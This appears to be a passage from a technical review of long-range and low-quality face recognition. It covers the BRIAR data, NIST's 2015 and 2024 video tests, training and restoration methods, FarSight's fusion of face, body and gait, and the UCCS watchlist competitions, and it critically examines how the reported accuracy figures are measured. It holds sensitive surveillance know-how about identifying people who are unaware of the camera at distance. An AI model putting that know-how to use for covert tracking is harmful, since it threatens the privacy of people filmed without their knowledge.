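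The test rules also affect the scores. Each probe is a clip of 5 to 15 seconds. "Face included" probes must contain at least one detectable face, with a head at least 20 pixels high. Clips with smaller, covered or absent faces go into a separate "face restricted" set. A face recognition score on the first set therefore leaves out people whose faces the camera didn't capture properly, much as LFW left out faces that its detector missed.

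The gallery can be unusually good. The "simple" version includes pictures of each person from many angles and videos of them walking. Three cameras on a stand 3.7 m tall take the still photographs from several downward angles, which should help to match probes from high cameras. The "blended" version is closer to police records. It keeps the full set for 60% of people, but includes only mugshots and indirect views from surveillance cameras for another 20%, and only videos of them walking towards the camera for the last 20%.

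Many BRIAR tests also let systems use more than the face. *Long-Range Biometric Identification in Real World Scenarios* (2024) evaluated five systems on clips from up to 500 m and at angles up to 30 degrees. The systems could use any visible feature, including body shape and gait, so their scores can't be treated as face recognition accuracy.

### NIST's video tests of 2015 and 2024

NIST has run its Face in Video Evaluation twice, both times on footage that it does not share with developers. Sixteen developers submitted 36 algorithms in 2015, and eleven submitted 31 in 2024. NEC, Cognitec and Neurotechnology, among others, took part in both. The 2024 rules allowed algorithms up to 1.5 seconds per person per frame on a single processor core. An algorithm that used all of this time would be far too slow for live video without more hardware.

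Hom and colleagues explain the scoring with the example of a woman called Marcia, who is in the gallery and visible throughout a clip. The software loses track of her twice and treats her as three people, so it runs three searches. At a threshold of 4.0, two searches fail because they score Marcia at 1.6 and 2.8, and the third succeeds with 4.5. NIST counts Marcia as found because one successful search in a clip is enough.

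To measure false positives, NIST uses a gallery that contains none of the people in the video and counts each person at most once. A longer clip gives the software more chances both to find an enrolled person and to falsely match someone who is not enrolled.

NIST has no false positive rates for 2015 because nobody knew how many people had walked past the cameras. The algorithms' own counts were too inconsistent to use, ranging from 8 to 150 faces per minute on the same video from a transport terminus. To compare the two evaluations, NIST therefore fixed the number of false positives for each set of videos and compared the lowest miss rates.

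| Videos | People in gallery | Hours of video | False positives | Best miss rate, 2015 | Best miss rate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding gate | 48,000 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Luggage | 4,800 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Sports arena | 480 | 133 | 200 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Concourse | 48,000 | 48 | 10 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Public space | 4,800 | 10 | 10 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Video journalism | 935 | 12 | 100 | 0.62 | 0.20 |

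In the concourse, the best software missed about a third of the wanted people in 2015 and a twentieth in 2024, with a hundred times as many people in the gallery as in the arena test. Ten false positives in 48 hours is about one every five hours. The hourly rate may be higher, because NIST's 2017 report gives only about 20 hours for its main concourse test, but a small team could still check that many alarms.

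The rows can't be used to rank places by difficulty, because the gallery sizes and the permitted false positives differ. The arena result is for a gallery of only 480 people, with 200 false positives allowed. Video journalism has the highest miss rate in 2024, even with 100 false positives allowed. Hom and colleagues attribute this to the celebrities often turning sideways and to their gallery pictures also being uncontrolled.

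The arena and concourse results each come from only 50 actors, filmed repeatedly, so one or two who are unusually easy or hard to recognise could noticeably change a miss rate of 0.03 or 0.05. None of these older sets covers long distances.

For 2024, NIST added videos taken from 300, 650 and 1,000 m in both weak and strong turbulence. The volunteers cooperated, the cameras had long lenses and the gallery held 48,000 people. Hom and colleagues found that, at a false positive identification rate of 1%, recognition was possible at 300 m even in strong turbulence. Accuracy fell sharply at 650 m and beyond, and it depended heavily on the algorithm.

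This fits the calculation above. With a Cn² of 10⁻¹³, the smear grows from 8 mm at 300 m to 27 mm at 650 m, which is nearly half the distance between the eyes. The result also suggests that recognition can still be possible at a D/r0 above 1.5, since a large lens would probably exceed that ratio at 300 m in strong turbulence.

NIST also tested footage of people standing still or walking around, filmed from drones and pole-mounted cameras at distances from close range to more than a kilometre. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range*, whose FarSight system took part in the evaluation, identifies the test data as BRIAR. The two galleries for this footage held an average of only 559 people, so their miss rates are not comparable with those from the gallery of 48,000.

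These 2024 results come from slides that Hom and colleagues presented in April 2025. NIST originally planned to publish the full report in late 2024 or early 2025 (*FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024*, 2024), but the slides give a later date of mid-2025. NIST's *Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* page, last updated in March 2025, lists only the report on the 2015 test.

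## How recognition systems are adapted to poor images

Developers can train a network on poor images, repair an image before recognition, combine many frames of a video, or add information about a person's body and gait. Many systems do several of these at once.

### Training on damaged photographs

Labelled photographs of poor quality are scarce, so developers use software to degrade good ones. They then train the network to place the embeddings of clean and degraded pictures of the same person close together.

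Robbins and colleagues trained DaliFace, the system they later tested through 770 m of air, on faces distorted by simulated turbulence at five strengths. Badly distorted faces produce large errors and could dominate early training, so the team gave them little weight at first and raised it gradually. This network did worse on fairly good images, so the finished system combines it with a second network trained only on clean photographs, and gives more weight to whichever network produces the embedding with the larger magnitude.

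The table shows what each step added. IJB-C contains web images, and TinyFace contains very small faces. The last column comes from the government dataset of real faces up to 500 m away.

| Version | IJB-C, same-person comparisons accepted at an FMR of 0.01% | TinyFace, rank-1 | Real distant faces, rank-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photographs only | 97.38% | 72.18% | 49.96% |
| Distorted photographs added | 96.91% | 74.11% | 56.52% |
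| Gradual weighting added | 96.92% | 74.22% | 56.77% |
| Second network added (DaliFace) | 97.40% | 73.98% | 56.93% |

(The 49.96% belongs to AdaFace, the method on which DaliFace builds.)

Nearly all the gain on distant faces came from adding distorted photographs. On IJB-C, however, the share of missed comparisons rose from 2.62% to 3.09%, an increase of almost a fifth. Adding the second network removed this loss but doubled the computation.

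On the surveillance videos of IJB-S, DaliFace ranked the right person first more often than AdaFace, with a rank-1 accuracy of 72.2% against 69.5%. But it did slightly worse on the measure that matters most for a watchlist, the true positive identification rate (TPIR) at a strict threshold. At a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 1%, its TPIR was 54.1%, against 54.9% for AdaFace.

### A margin that depends on quality

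Where ArcFace's margin is fixed, AdaFace, from 2022, varies it with the length of the embedding, which tends to be shorter for poor images. It first converts the length into a quality value q:

q = 0.33 × (length − average length) ÷ standard deviation of the lengths

and limits the result to between −1 and 1. If θ is the angle between the photograph and its own person's centre, the score for the right person during training is

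s × [cos(θ − m × q) − m × (1 + q)]

where s is a fixed scale and the margin m is usually 0.4. For a very poor image, q is −1 and the bracket becomes cos(θ + 0.4), an angular margin like ArcFace's. For an average image it is cos θ − 0.4, and for a very good one cos(θ − 0.4) − 0.8.

The purpose becomes clear from how strongly each photograph corrects the network. The margin multiplies the correction by sin(θ − m × q) ÷ sin θ. For a very good image, this factor is 0.25 if the photograph is already 30 degrees from its centre and 0.99 if it is 100 degrees away, so the network learns mostly from sharp photographs that it gets wrong. For a very poor image the factors are 1.60 and 0.85. A blurred photograph far from its centre counts for relatively little, because it may be unrecognisable. (A second factor, which depends on how sure the network already is of the right answer, applies as well.)

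AdaFace's measured gain over ArcFace is modest. Robbins and colleagues found that, with both trained on the same images, AdaFace scored 72.0% on TinyFace and 50.0% on the real distant faces, compared with 71.1% and 47.4% for ArcFace. Better training data made a larger difference on TinyFace, where an AdaFace network trained on an older web collection had scored only 68.2%.

Embedding length is a doubtful guide to quality in long-range footage. Robbins and Boult had already found that stronger turbulence could make the embeddings of MagFace, a related method, longer again. *TransFIRA+* (Tu, Narayan and colleagues, 2026) compared MagFace's quality scores with how recognisable each image was to two other networks. The rank correlations were 0.57 and 0.60 on IJB-C, but only 0.14 and 0.05 on BRIAR. This matters less while developers train AdaFace on web photographs, where length works fairly well,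 but it could matter a lot if they train on distant faces or use length to choose frames.

### Misaligned faces and small adapters

KP-RPE, short for keypoint relative position encoding, tackles bad alignment. It works inside a vision transformer, a network that cuts the face into square patches and calculates how much each patch should draw on every other. Such networks commonly add a bias that depends on how far apart two patches are. As *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* sets out, KP-RPE makes that bias depend on the face's landmarks too:

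B(i, j) = F(P)[d(i, j)]

Here d(i, j) is the offset between patches i and j, P contains the landmark positions, and F converts P into a table of biases. The table changes if the face is too low in the crop or tilted, so the network can still relate an eye to a mouth.

KP-RPE scores 75.8% on TinyFace, compared with the 72.3% that Robbins and colleagues report for their best AdaFace network. The two networks also differ in architecture, so the gap can't be attributed to the encoding alone. KP-RPE still relies on facial landmarks, so if the software misplaces an eye on a dark or tiny face, KP-RPE adapts to the wrong face shape.

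Retraining a whole network on a small set of surveillance faces can destroy what it learned from millions of web photographs. To avoid this, PETALface (2025) leaves the original weights unchanged and adds two small adapters, each made of narrow matrices with few parameters to train. One adapter suits good images and the other poor ones. An image quality score decides how to mix them, so the method depends on that score being accurate. A sharp gallery portrait and a blurred probe therefore pass through slightly different versions of the same network. The paper reports better results on low-resolution faces with little loss on good ones, after training only 0.48% as many parameters as full retraining would need.

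### Repairing the picture first

Restoration is practical because it works with a recognition system the operator already owns. However, the invented detail can make the face look like someone else's.

Nair, Mei and Patel (2022), in *AT-DDPM*, tried to remove turbulence with a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noise into pictures step by step. They started from the distorted photograph with some noise added, which keeps the rough shape of the face, because starting from pure noise leaves the model free to invent one. They compared several methods on frames of 50 people from BRIAR, filmed from 200 and 400 m, using ArcFace for recognition. In the table, a lower naturalness score means a more natural-looking picture.

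| Picture | Naturalness score | Right person first | Right person in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted frame | 16.7 | 26% | 46% |
| Restored by GFPGAN | 6.9 | 26% | 60% |
| Restored by LTT-GAN | 5.5 | 20% | 62% |
| Restored by AT-DDPM | 6.3 | 32% | 66% |

Clear photographs of the same people scored 5.9, so by this measure LTT-GAN's faces looked more natural than real ones. But ArcFace ranked the correct person first less often with LTT-GAN's faces than with the unprocessed frames. Nair and colleagues also noticed that LTT-GAN had changed eye colour and face shape in other test images.

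The test included 50 people, so each counts for two percentage points, and AT-DDPM's gain in correct first-place matches amounts to three people. The gains in top-five matches were larger, and even LTT-GAN improved on that measure. Restoration may therefore help an investigator who looks through a list of candidates more than it helps an automatic alarm. On a second set of distant faces, where the distortion was apparently milder, AT-DDPM raised the share of people correctly ranked first from 35% to 62%.

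*Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* describes FarSight, a long-range system that restores a face from several video frames instead of one. Its restoration network was trained to produce images that stay close to the output of an existing restoration network and that a recognition network assigns to the right person. The second goal penalises invented details that look good but change the identity.

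Even so, restoration improved accuracy only slightly. At a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1%, the share of same-person comparisons accepted rose from 62.9% to 64.1%, and at a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 1%, the miss rate fell from 52.4% to 49.9%. This was still better than the older super-resolution networks that Cheng and colleagues tried on QMUL-SurvFace, most of which reduced accuracy. FarSight's recognition network had also been trained on BRIAR footage, so it had probably already learned to handle much of the distortion.

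### Artificial damage against real CCTV

In *CVBL-CCTV-Face Dataset for Real-World Face Enhancement and Recognition in Surveillance*, Das, Yadav and colleagues (2026) report the newest test of restoration on surveillance images. They filmed people indoors with an ordinary 8-megapixel dome camera and took good portraits of them separately. The dataset covers 223 people and includes caps, lowered heads and faces half hidden by doors. The face detector sometimes detected hands and toes as faces.

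The team ran four enhancement networks on the camera images and passed the results to an unchanged recognition network. They tested each enhancement network as its developers had released it, then after further training on artificially degraded portraits, and finally after further training on real camera images. Without enhancement, rank-1 accuracy was 62.6%.

| Enhancement network | As released | Trained on artificial damage | Trained on real CCTV |
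|---|---|---|---|
| PiSA-SR | 64.8% | 67.8% | 3.2% |
| TSD-SR | 64.5% | 70.1% | 33.3% |
| CodeFormer | 57.7% | 59.2% | 40.2% |
| RestoreFormer++ | 59.5% | 67.5% | 62.8% |

Training on artificially degraded portraits worked best for all four networks, though CodeFormer still gave worse results than no enhancement. When a portrait is degraded artificially, the original shows exactly how every part of the restored face should look. Real footage probably did so badly because it has no such original. Each camera image is paired with a portrait taken at another moment, with a different pose and expression, so the network learns from contradictory examples. PiSA-SR's drop to 3.2% is therefore stronger evidence against this training method than against the value of real footage.

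The gain from 62.6% to 70.1% may be overstated, because the training set seems to include everyone in the test. Das and colleagues state that they used different people for training and testing, but they also describe training images in 223 folders, and the whole dataset contains only 223 people. If the sets did overlap, the enhancement networks were trained on portraits of the same people whose images they later had to restore, and might have learned to make blurred faces resemble those portraits. An operator could likewise train a network on the faces in a watchlist, but this would be risky because the network could also make a stranger resemble someone on the list. The test did not measure this risk because it included no strangers.

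### Choosing and weighting video frames

A person who walks past a camera may appear in hundreds of frames, many of them useless. A weighted average of the embeddings lets the clear ones count for more:

template = (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where z is the embedding of each frame and w is its weight. The difficulty is choosing the weights.

Tu and colleagues use the recognition network itself to assess each training image. They calculate how similar the image's embedding is to the average for the right person, and how similar it is to the average for the closest wrong person. The first similarity measures how typical the image is of its person. Subtracting the second from the first shows whether the network would identify the person correctly. If the similarities are 0.5 and 0.3, the difference is 0.2, and the image is useful. If they are 0.2 and 0.3, the difference is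 −0.1, and the network would match the image to somebody else.

In street footage, the person's identity is unknown, so a copy of the recognition network learns to predict both numbers from the image alone. The system then discards frames with a predicted difference of zero or less and weights the rest by predicted similarity. The table shows the share of same-person comparisons accepted on BRIAR at a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1%.

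| How the template is made | ArcFace, trained on web photographs | CosFace, trained on BRIAR |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 42.7% | 90.8% |
| Weighted | 62.7% | 96.2% |
| Filtered | 87.2% | 98.5% |
| Filtered and weighted | 87.2% | 98.9% |

Bad frames had evidently degraded the templates, especially for the network that had never trained on such footage. On IJB-C, where most images are of decent quality, the same procedure raised ArcFace's score only from 97.3% to 98.1%.

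Tu and colleagues put more emphasis on the results at a false match rate of one in a million, where ArcFace rose from 8.5% to 59.8%. That figure is less trustworthy because the test's 615 people form fewer than 190,000 different pairs, too few to measure such a low rate reliably.

### Good-looking and recognisable are different things

Keeping the frames that look best may not give the same benefit. Jiang and colleagues provide evidence that how good a face image looks differs from how useful it is for recognition. For SFIQA-Bench, their set of 5,004 surveillance faces, 100 people rated noise, sharpness, colour, contrast, fidelity and overall quality on a five-point scale, with about 25 ratings per picture.

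The researchers compared these ratings with scores from existing quality software. SER-FIQ, which checks how stable an embedding remains when parts of the recognition network are switched off at random, had a rank correlation of only 0.47 with overall quality. Another recognition-based method, SDD-FIQA, reached 0.59 even after retraining on the ratings. DSL-FIQA, designed to predict human opinion, reached 0.94.

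These results don't show which score is better for choosing frames, because SFIQA-Bench has no recognition test. Its fidelity ratings reflect only whether a face looked invented to raters who saw one picture at a time. They could mark down a warped mouth, but they couldn't tell if a convincing face belonged to the wrong person.

*TransFIRA+* tested the effect of Gaussian blur on recognition using IJB-C images. Light blur left the average similarity to the right person at 0.63 and the lead over the closest wrong person at 0.33. Moderate blur cut that lead to 0.29, and heavy blur cut it to 0.08. A slightly blurred picture can therefore look worse to a person while being just as useful to the network. On BRIAR, the predicted similarity had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the true similarity for the BRIAR-trained network, compared with 0.50 for the best rival score.

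Such a score is specific to one network, and an image that suits one network may be useless to another. A buyer who replaces the recognition software would normally have to retrain the frame selector. The selector also requires running a second full-sized network on every frame.

### Accuracy gained by throwing faces away

Discarding a bad frame is harmless if better frames of the same person remain. If none remain, the system has no template and cannot find that person.

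Suppose a camera records 100 clips of people on a watchlist. Sixty are clear, and the system correctly identifies the person in 54 of them. The other 40 are poor, and it correctly identifies the person in 8, so the overall hit rate is 62%. If the system skips the poor clips and the test leaves them out, the hit rate rises to 54 out of 60, or 90%, even though recognition hasn't improved and the system makes eight fewer correct identifications.

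Tu and colleagues don't say how many face templates their filter removed on BRIAR, but the number of lost comparisons can be estimated from their percentages. All the unfiltered results are consistent with 260 same-person comparisons. ArcFace's 42.69%, for example, is 111 out of 260. ArcFace's filtered results are consistent with 249 comparisons instead, and 87.15% is 217 out of 249. So 11 comparisons seem to have been dropped because every frame of a person failed the filter. Counting them as misses gives 217 out of 260, or 83.5%. Most of the improvement was therefore real, but 3.7 percentage points of it came from the smaller total. For the BRIAR-trained network, the total apparently stayed at 260.

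The same researchers used a stricter rule when they tested body recognition on video from several cameras. They used hand-drawn labels to fix the list of people's appearances, and kept an appearance on the list even if the detector found nothing in it. An appearance that should have matched but had no template still counted against the system. They scored the results by mean average precision.

Under this rule, filtering lost its advantage, and weighting without filtering gave the best result on both datasets. Adding filtering to the best weighting reduced coverage, the share of correct matches that the system could score at all, from 77.2% to 70.6% on one dataset, and precision fell from 63.0% to 61.6%. On the other dataset, coverage fell from 80.1% to 72.1% and precision from 26.4% to 26.0%, though the drop in precision was small enough to be chance.

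A fair test can therefore fix the list of clips before running any software, count every enrolled person without a template as a miss (as NIST does), and publish the share of clips that the system refused. Refusing a clip can still be sensible in practice if the person can look at the camera again, such as at a gate, but this is seldom possible with a passer-by on a street.

### Adding the body and the walk: FarSight

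When the face is too small or turned away, the body may still be visible. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* describes how FarSight combines face, body shape and gait (the way a person walks). One detector finds bodies and faces together, and a second must confirm each body, because the first sometimes mistook traffic cones for people. A tracker then follows each person through the clip. The system restores the face image where this seems useful, and separate networks produce embeddings for the face, body and gait.

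The last step merges the three similarity scores. FarSight estimates the quality of the face as a number W between 0 and 1, then calculates

final score = W × (score that favours the face) + (1 − W) × (score that favours body and gait)

A clear face thus dominates the result, and a blurred one has less influence.

The main test uses BRIAR clips filmed from far away or from above. "Visible face" means the clips BRIAR labels "face included", and "no usable face" means those it labels "face restricted". "Accepted" is the share of same-person comparisons accepted at a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1%. "Top 20" is the share of searches that rank the right person among the first 20, and "missed" is the miss rate at a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 1%.

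| Information used | Visible face: accepted | Top 20 | Missed | No usable face: accepted | Top 20 | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 66.4% | 80.0% | 57.1% | 30.7% | 42.9% | 82.5% |
| Gait | 66.3% | 93.2% | 75.9% | 61.2% | 90.6% | 78.3% |
| Body shape | 55.4% | 82.9% | 83.1% | 47.8% | 79.1% | 86.6% |
| All three | 83.1% | 95.5% | 44.9% | 65.0% | 91.0% | 69.3% |

Gait was excellent at producing a shortlist but poor at telling enrolled people from strangers. It ranked the right person in the top 20 in 93% of searches where the face was visible, but even then it missed 76% of enrolled people at the watchlist threshold. When visible, the face was the best single source for rejecting strangers. Combining all three sources clearly helped, but the full system still missed 45% of enrolled people with usable faces and 69% of those without.

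Some of the middle "gait" network's success probably comes from cues other than walking, because it works from colour video instead of outlines and one of its branches extracts body shape. BRIAR includes changes of clothes, which makes it harder for the network to rely on clothing.

The developers also switched individual parts on and off, using an older, smaller version of the test. These results are for clips with visible faces.

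| Part added | Applied to | Accepted, without → with | Missed, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoration trained together with recognition | Face | 62.9% → 64.1% | 52.4% → 49.9% |
| Training that includes strangers | Gait | 51.6% → 54.8% | 79.7% → 77.4% |
| Quality-based merging in place of simple merging | All three | 77.8% → 81.0% | 49.1% → 42.9% |

Merging by quality reduced misses the most. When no face was usable, it raised acceptance only from 56.1% to 56.6%, as expected with no good face to favour. Acceptance for the face module as a whole rose from 48.5% in the first version of FarSight to 66.4%. The developers credit KP-RPE and restoration, but restoration made little difference in the table above, and they give no separate result for KP-RPE.

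The paper's summary takes its 34.1-point gain in verification from clips without a usable face, but its gains in the two identification tasks from clips with one. This is hardly misleading, because the verification gain on clips with a usable face was also 34 points.

Recognition by gait and body shape needs suitable gallery material. The 1,099 people in FarSight's main galleries have on average about 90 photographs and 11 videos each, whereas gait can't be matched against a police watchlist with only one portrait per person. In NIST's test on BRIAR footage, where the gallery held one frontal photograph per person, FarSight missed 32% at an FPIR of 1%, compared with 53% and 66% for two commercial systems. The 32% is lower than the 45% above, but the galleries differ, and the one in NIST's test includes good mugshot-type portraits. FarSight was also trained on other people from the same BRIAR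 collections, an advantage the commercial systems probably lacked.

Speed is another constraint. The complete system processes about seven frames a second of ordinary high-definition video, and about three of 4K video, on server graphics cards. To keep up with a camera that records 25 frames a second, it would have to skip frames, and it may skip the one in which the person looked up.

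## Strangers and false detections: the outdoor tests at the University of Colorado

The University of Colorado Colorado Springs (UCCS) photographed students who, unlike the BRIAR volunteers, didn't know about the camera. The tests built on these pictures include thousands of faces of people who aren't on the watchlist. Researchers have run three open competitions with the photographs, in 2017, 2018 and 2024. Each system had to find the faces in pictures of a busy pavement, name the students on the watchlist and ignore everybody else.

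### The photographs

The telephoto camera took one image per second of people 100 to 150 m away, on 20 days in 2012 and 2013. According to the UCCS dataset, the camera stood in an office. The dataset's first release had 6,337 images of 308 people. Branches and lamp posts hid some of the faces.

A labelled student typically appears in a run of about ten images, and only about a fifth of the labelled students appear on more than one day. According to the University of Zurich's *UCCS Watchlist Challenge*, the researchers first marked only fully visible faces and added heavily covered ones later. The set therefore probably became harder as it grew from 70,000 faces to more than 85,000.

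Naming the faces was harder than marking them. Terrance Boult, one of the set's makers, says in *UCCS research for facial recognition proved technology not ready*, an article in the campus newspaper The Scribe, that the pictures are too poor for him to recognise a person in every one. Many faces of enrolled students were labelled "unknown", which had a large effect on the scores.

### Two kinds of false match

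A watchlist system can match a stranger to someone on the list. It can also match a misdetection, which is a piece of background that the detector reported as a face. In both cases, the operator gets a false alert naming someone on the list.

A stricter detector mistakes fewer background areas for faces but misses more blurred and half-hidden faces. For the 2018 competition, the organisers lowered the thresholds of a standard detector, MTCNN, to catch the difficult faces. It still missed about 20% of them and marked many background areas as faces, according to *Running baseline experiments and evaluations*, a PyPI page about the competition's software. The recognition stage then has to reject those areas. Günther and colleagues call the open-set test of IJB-A incomplete because it doesn't count an error when a system assigns a person's identity to a false detection.

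Misdetections also distort the usual false positive identification rate (FPIR), which divides false matches by the number of searches that should find nobody. Suppose two systems process the same 100 images, which contain 100 strangers' faces, and each raises 20 false alarms. If the first system's detector reports no background as faces, its rate is 20 out of 100, or 20%. If the second system's detector reports 900 pieces of background as faces, its rate is 20 out of 1,000, or 2%, so it scores better even though its detector is worse.

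The 2024 competition therefore used false positive identifications per image:

FPIPI(T) = strangers' faces and misdetections scoring at or above T ÷ number of camera images

Both systems in the example have an FPIPI of 0.2. The drawback of FPIPI is that it depends on how many people are in the pictures. The same system with the same threshold will have a lower FPIPI on a quiet street than on a crowded one, even if it is equally likely on both streets to mistake any one stranger for somebody on the list.

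### 2017: nearly 90% of faces, and 30,000 false matches

For the first competition, Günther and colleagues supplied a training set with 11,012 labelled faces of 1,085 enrolled students, along with faces of strangers. The test set had 12,636 faces of enrolled students and 23,517 faces of strangers. The competition compared a simple baseline with three recognition systems: one from UCCS itself, LqfNet from Karlsruhe and CVSSP from the University of Surrey.

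The organisers counted false identifications over the whole test set instead of dividing them by the number of images. The table shows the share of enrolled students' faces that each system correctly identified at a given allowed number of false identifications.

| System | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | Up to 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCCS | 0.5% | 2.5% | 22.9% | 54.3% | 54.3% |
| CVSSP | 0.3% | 1.8% | 19.0% | 82.1% | 89.2% |
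| LqfNet | 0.5% | 2.4% | 5.9% | 62.0% | 70.6% |
| Baseline | 0.3% | 2.0% | 17.7% | 26.3% | 27.5% |

CVSSP identified almost 90% of the enrolled students' faces, which impressed the organisers. But it also made more than 30,000 false identifications, which is nearly three for every correct one and more than the number of strangers' faces in the test. At least 6,500 of the false identifications must have come from areas that nobody had marked as a face. Some of these areas were real faces that the annotators had overlooked, but many were probably background.

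The other two submitted systems rejected almost all of their misdetections. LqfNet multiplied its recognition score by the detector's confidence, so a low-confidence detection could score high only if it closely resembled an enrolled student. The UCCS system used a statistical model of how far a face can differ from a student's known pictures and still belong to that student. CVSSP did not handle background separately, and at its lowest thresholds it gave a student's name to every misdetection.

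### How wrong labels changed the result

The organisers suspected that many "unknown" faces belonged to enrolled students. Since they had little time before publication, they used the competitors' results to correct the labels. They first added 3,885 faces that most of the submitted detectors had found but the annotators hadn't marked. Then they gave each face without a name the name of a student if all three submitted recognition systems ranked that student first. This relabelled 2,676 unknown faces in the test set as enrolled students.

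At 1,000 false identifications, the UCCS system correctly identified 2,892 of 12,636 enrolled faces, or 23%. With the new labels, the UCCS and CVSSP systems each identified about half.

The change is so large because a wrong label can both turn a correct answer into an error and raise the threshold for every other face. To allow 1,000 false identifications, the organisers set the threshold at roughly the 1,000th highest score among strangers and misdetections. An enrolled student labelled "unknown" can easily get one of those high scores, because the match is correct. The higher threshold then makes the system miss other students whose labels are right.

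This method of correction is circular, because the organisers used the systems' outputs to correct the labels and then scored the same systems against them. All three systems identify each of the 2,676 added faces "correctly" because their agreement determined the label. If all three mistake a lookalike for the same person, the benchmark records that mistake as correct. A face on which they disagree remains labelled as a stranger, even if one of them is right, so a better system that recognised it would be penalised.

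The easy added faces explain only part of the improvement, however. Half of the 15,312 enrolled faces in the corrected set is about 7,650, so even if all 2,676 added faces were hits, about 4,980 of the original 12,636 (39%) must have been hits too. The lower threshold therefore raised the hit rate on the original faces from 23% to at least about 39%.

Shared mistakes are unlikely to explain much of that. The organisers checked around 100 of the new names in a separate validation set and found one error. With a sample that small, the true error rate could be as high as about 5%, or some 130 wrong names in the test set. That many would matter a lot at a limit of 100 false identifications but fairly little at 1,000. The original 23% was therefore much too low, and "about half" is probably closer to the truth, though somewhat too high.

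### The same student on another day

Most of the enrolled students appeared on only one day, so their gallery pictures and probes could come from the same walk, with the same hat, hairstyle and light. Günther and colleagues therefore separately scored the students who were photographed again on another day. With the corrected labels, every system identified fewer than 20% of these faces at 1,000 false identifications, and fewer than 3% at 100.

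The best systems found about half of all enrolled faces at the same limit, so they must have found more than half of the same-day ones. The different-day figure is the relevant one for a watchlist, because the police rarely have a picture of a suspect taken the same day.

The size of the gap is uncertain. Only 209 students appeared on different days, and they may have differed from the others in ways besides the date. The published counts also contain an error. They total 35,079 faces (20,647 same-day and 14,432 different-day), but the corrected test set has only 15,312 faces of enrolled students. The gap is wide enough that this error doesn't cast doubt on its direction, but it isn't clear how many faces the 20% refers to.

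### Training a system to ignore strangers

The organisers presented the results of the 2018 competition in a poster. A laboratory at the University of Arkansas says it won both the detection and recognition parts.

In *Open-Set Face Recognition with Maximal Entropy and Objectosphere Loss*, Vareto, Linghu and colleagues (2023) tested whether a system can learn to reject strangers, using the older version of the set, with 1,085 enrolled students. They kept a large face network unchanged and trained a small one on its embeddings. During training, the small network gives each face a probability of being each enrolled student. The target is 100% for the right student if the face is enrolled, and the same probability for every student, about 0.09%, if the face is a stranger's. The training also applies a margin to enrolled faces, as ArcFace's does.

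With ArcFace embeddings, this raised the true positive identification rate (TPIR) from 70.1% to 73.3% at an FPIR of 1%, and from 35.1% to 36.1% at an FPIR of 0.1%. The gain was larger for an older network, VGGFace2, which went from 44.9% to 56.7% at an FPIR of 1%. So the extra training mostly helped embeddings that were poorly suited to these pictures. The operator also has to retrain the small network whenever someone joins the watchlist, which took about 80 minutes on one graphics card in this test.

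On Labeled Faces in the Wild, the same ArcFace network without the extra training reached a TPIR of 99.5% at an FPIR of 1%. The drop to 70.1% on the Colorado pictures is large even when both tests use open-set identification, although they differ in how many people they enrol and how many pictures they have of each person.

Vareto and colleagues counted MTCNN's misdetections as strangers when they calculated the FPIR. As in the example with two detectors, many easily rejected background patches would make that rate look low. Their figures are useful for comparing methods that use the same detector, but they don't show what fraction of real passers-by would trigger an alarm.

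### 2024: a separate watchlist

Kasım and colleagues changed how gallery pictures and probes were chosen for the third competition. Earlier versions had drawn both at random from the same material, so many matches were between pictures taken under nearly identical conditions. The new version has a watchlist of 1,000 students, each with ten good pictures from a single sequence of images. The test set has 20,534 images with 57,368 marked faces, 31,512 of them belonging to people on the watchlist. Where possible, the organisers chose test images from a different sequence than the gallery pictures. Only about 40% of the watchlist students appear on two or more days, so many probes still come from the same day as the gallery.

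The organisers had also cleaned the labels again, this time with software and checks by hand. They compared the faces under each name with one another, then looked for the same person under different names.

Four teams, both outside and in-house, entered nine recognition systems. The table shows the true positive identification rate (TPIR) of the five best and of the organisers' baseline. At one image per second, an hour of filming produces 3,600 images, so a rate of 0.01 false positive identifications per image (FPIPI) means 36 false matches an hour.

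| | FPIPI 0.001 | FPIPI 0.01 | FPIPI 0.1 | FPIPI 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False matches in the whole test | 21 | 205 | 2,053 | 20,534 |
| False matches per hour | 3.6 | 36 | 360 | 3,600 |
| AdaFace | 11.1% | 31.6% | 74.3% | **92.1%** |
| MEL | 12.0% | 32.6% | **74.6%** | 88.6% |
| Dermalog, large detector | **16.4%** | 37.0% | 72.3% | 79.0% |
| Dermalog, small detector | 15.4% | **37.4%** | 71.4% | 78.7% |
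| DaliFace | 3.6% | 28.6% | 74.4% | 86.7% |
| MagFace baseline | 7.2% | 31.4% | 62.3% | 70.9% |

The best figures, 16%, 37%, 75% and 92%, come from four different systems. The official ranking, which adds up each system's four rates, put AdaFace first, but an operator who could check only 36 false matches an hour would have done better with either Dermalog system.

Dermalog, a biometrics company, checks how well each facial landmark is visible and discards faces that look likely to produce a bad match. This removed about 17% of the watchlist faces, which count as misses, so its systems could never identify much more than 79% of them. The filtering also reduced false alarms, and the systems stayed below one false match per image even without a threshold.

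MEL applies the method of Vareto and colleagues to AdaFace embeddings and trains on 1,600 strangers from the validation images. Compared with plain AdaFace, it gained about one percentage point at the two strictest settings and lost more than three at the loosest. DaliFace's 3.6% may be a poor measure of its recognition network, because the detector used with it supplied boxes without landmarks and the team had to resize the faces instead of aligning them properly.

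Without a threshold, the baseline made 25.6 false matches per image, or about 526,000 in total. At least 95% of them must have been misdetections, since the test contains only 25,856 strangers' faces. A threshold that cut false matches to one per image lowered the TPIR only from 73.6% to 70.9%, so most background evidently scored low enough to reject easily. Strangers' faces were harder to reject. The best systems could reject 90% of them while still identifying about 78% of the watchlist faces, but the rejection rate dropped steeply below that threshold.

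### What 36 false matches an hour means

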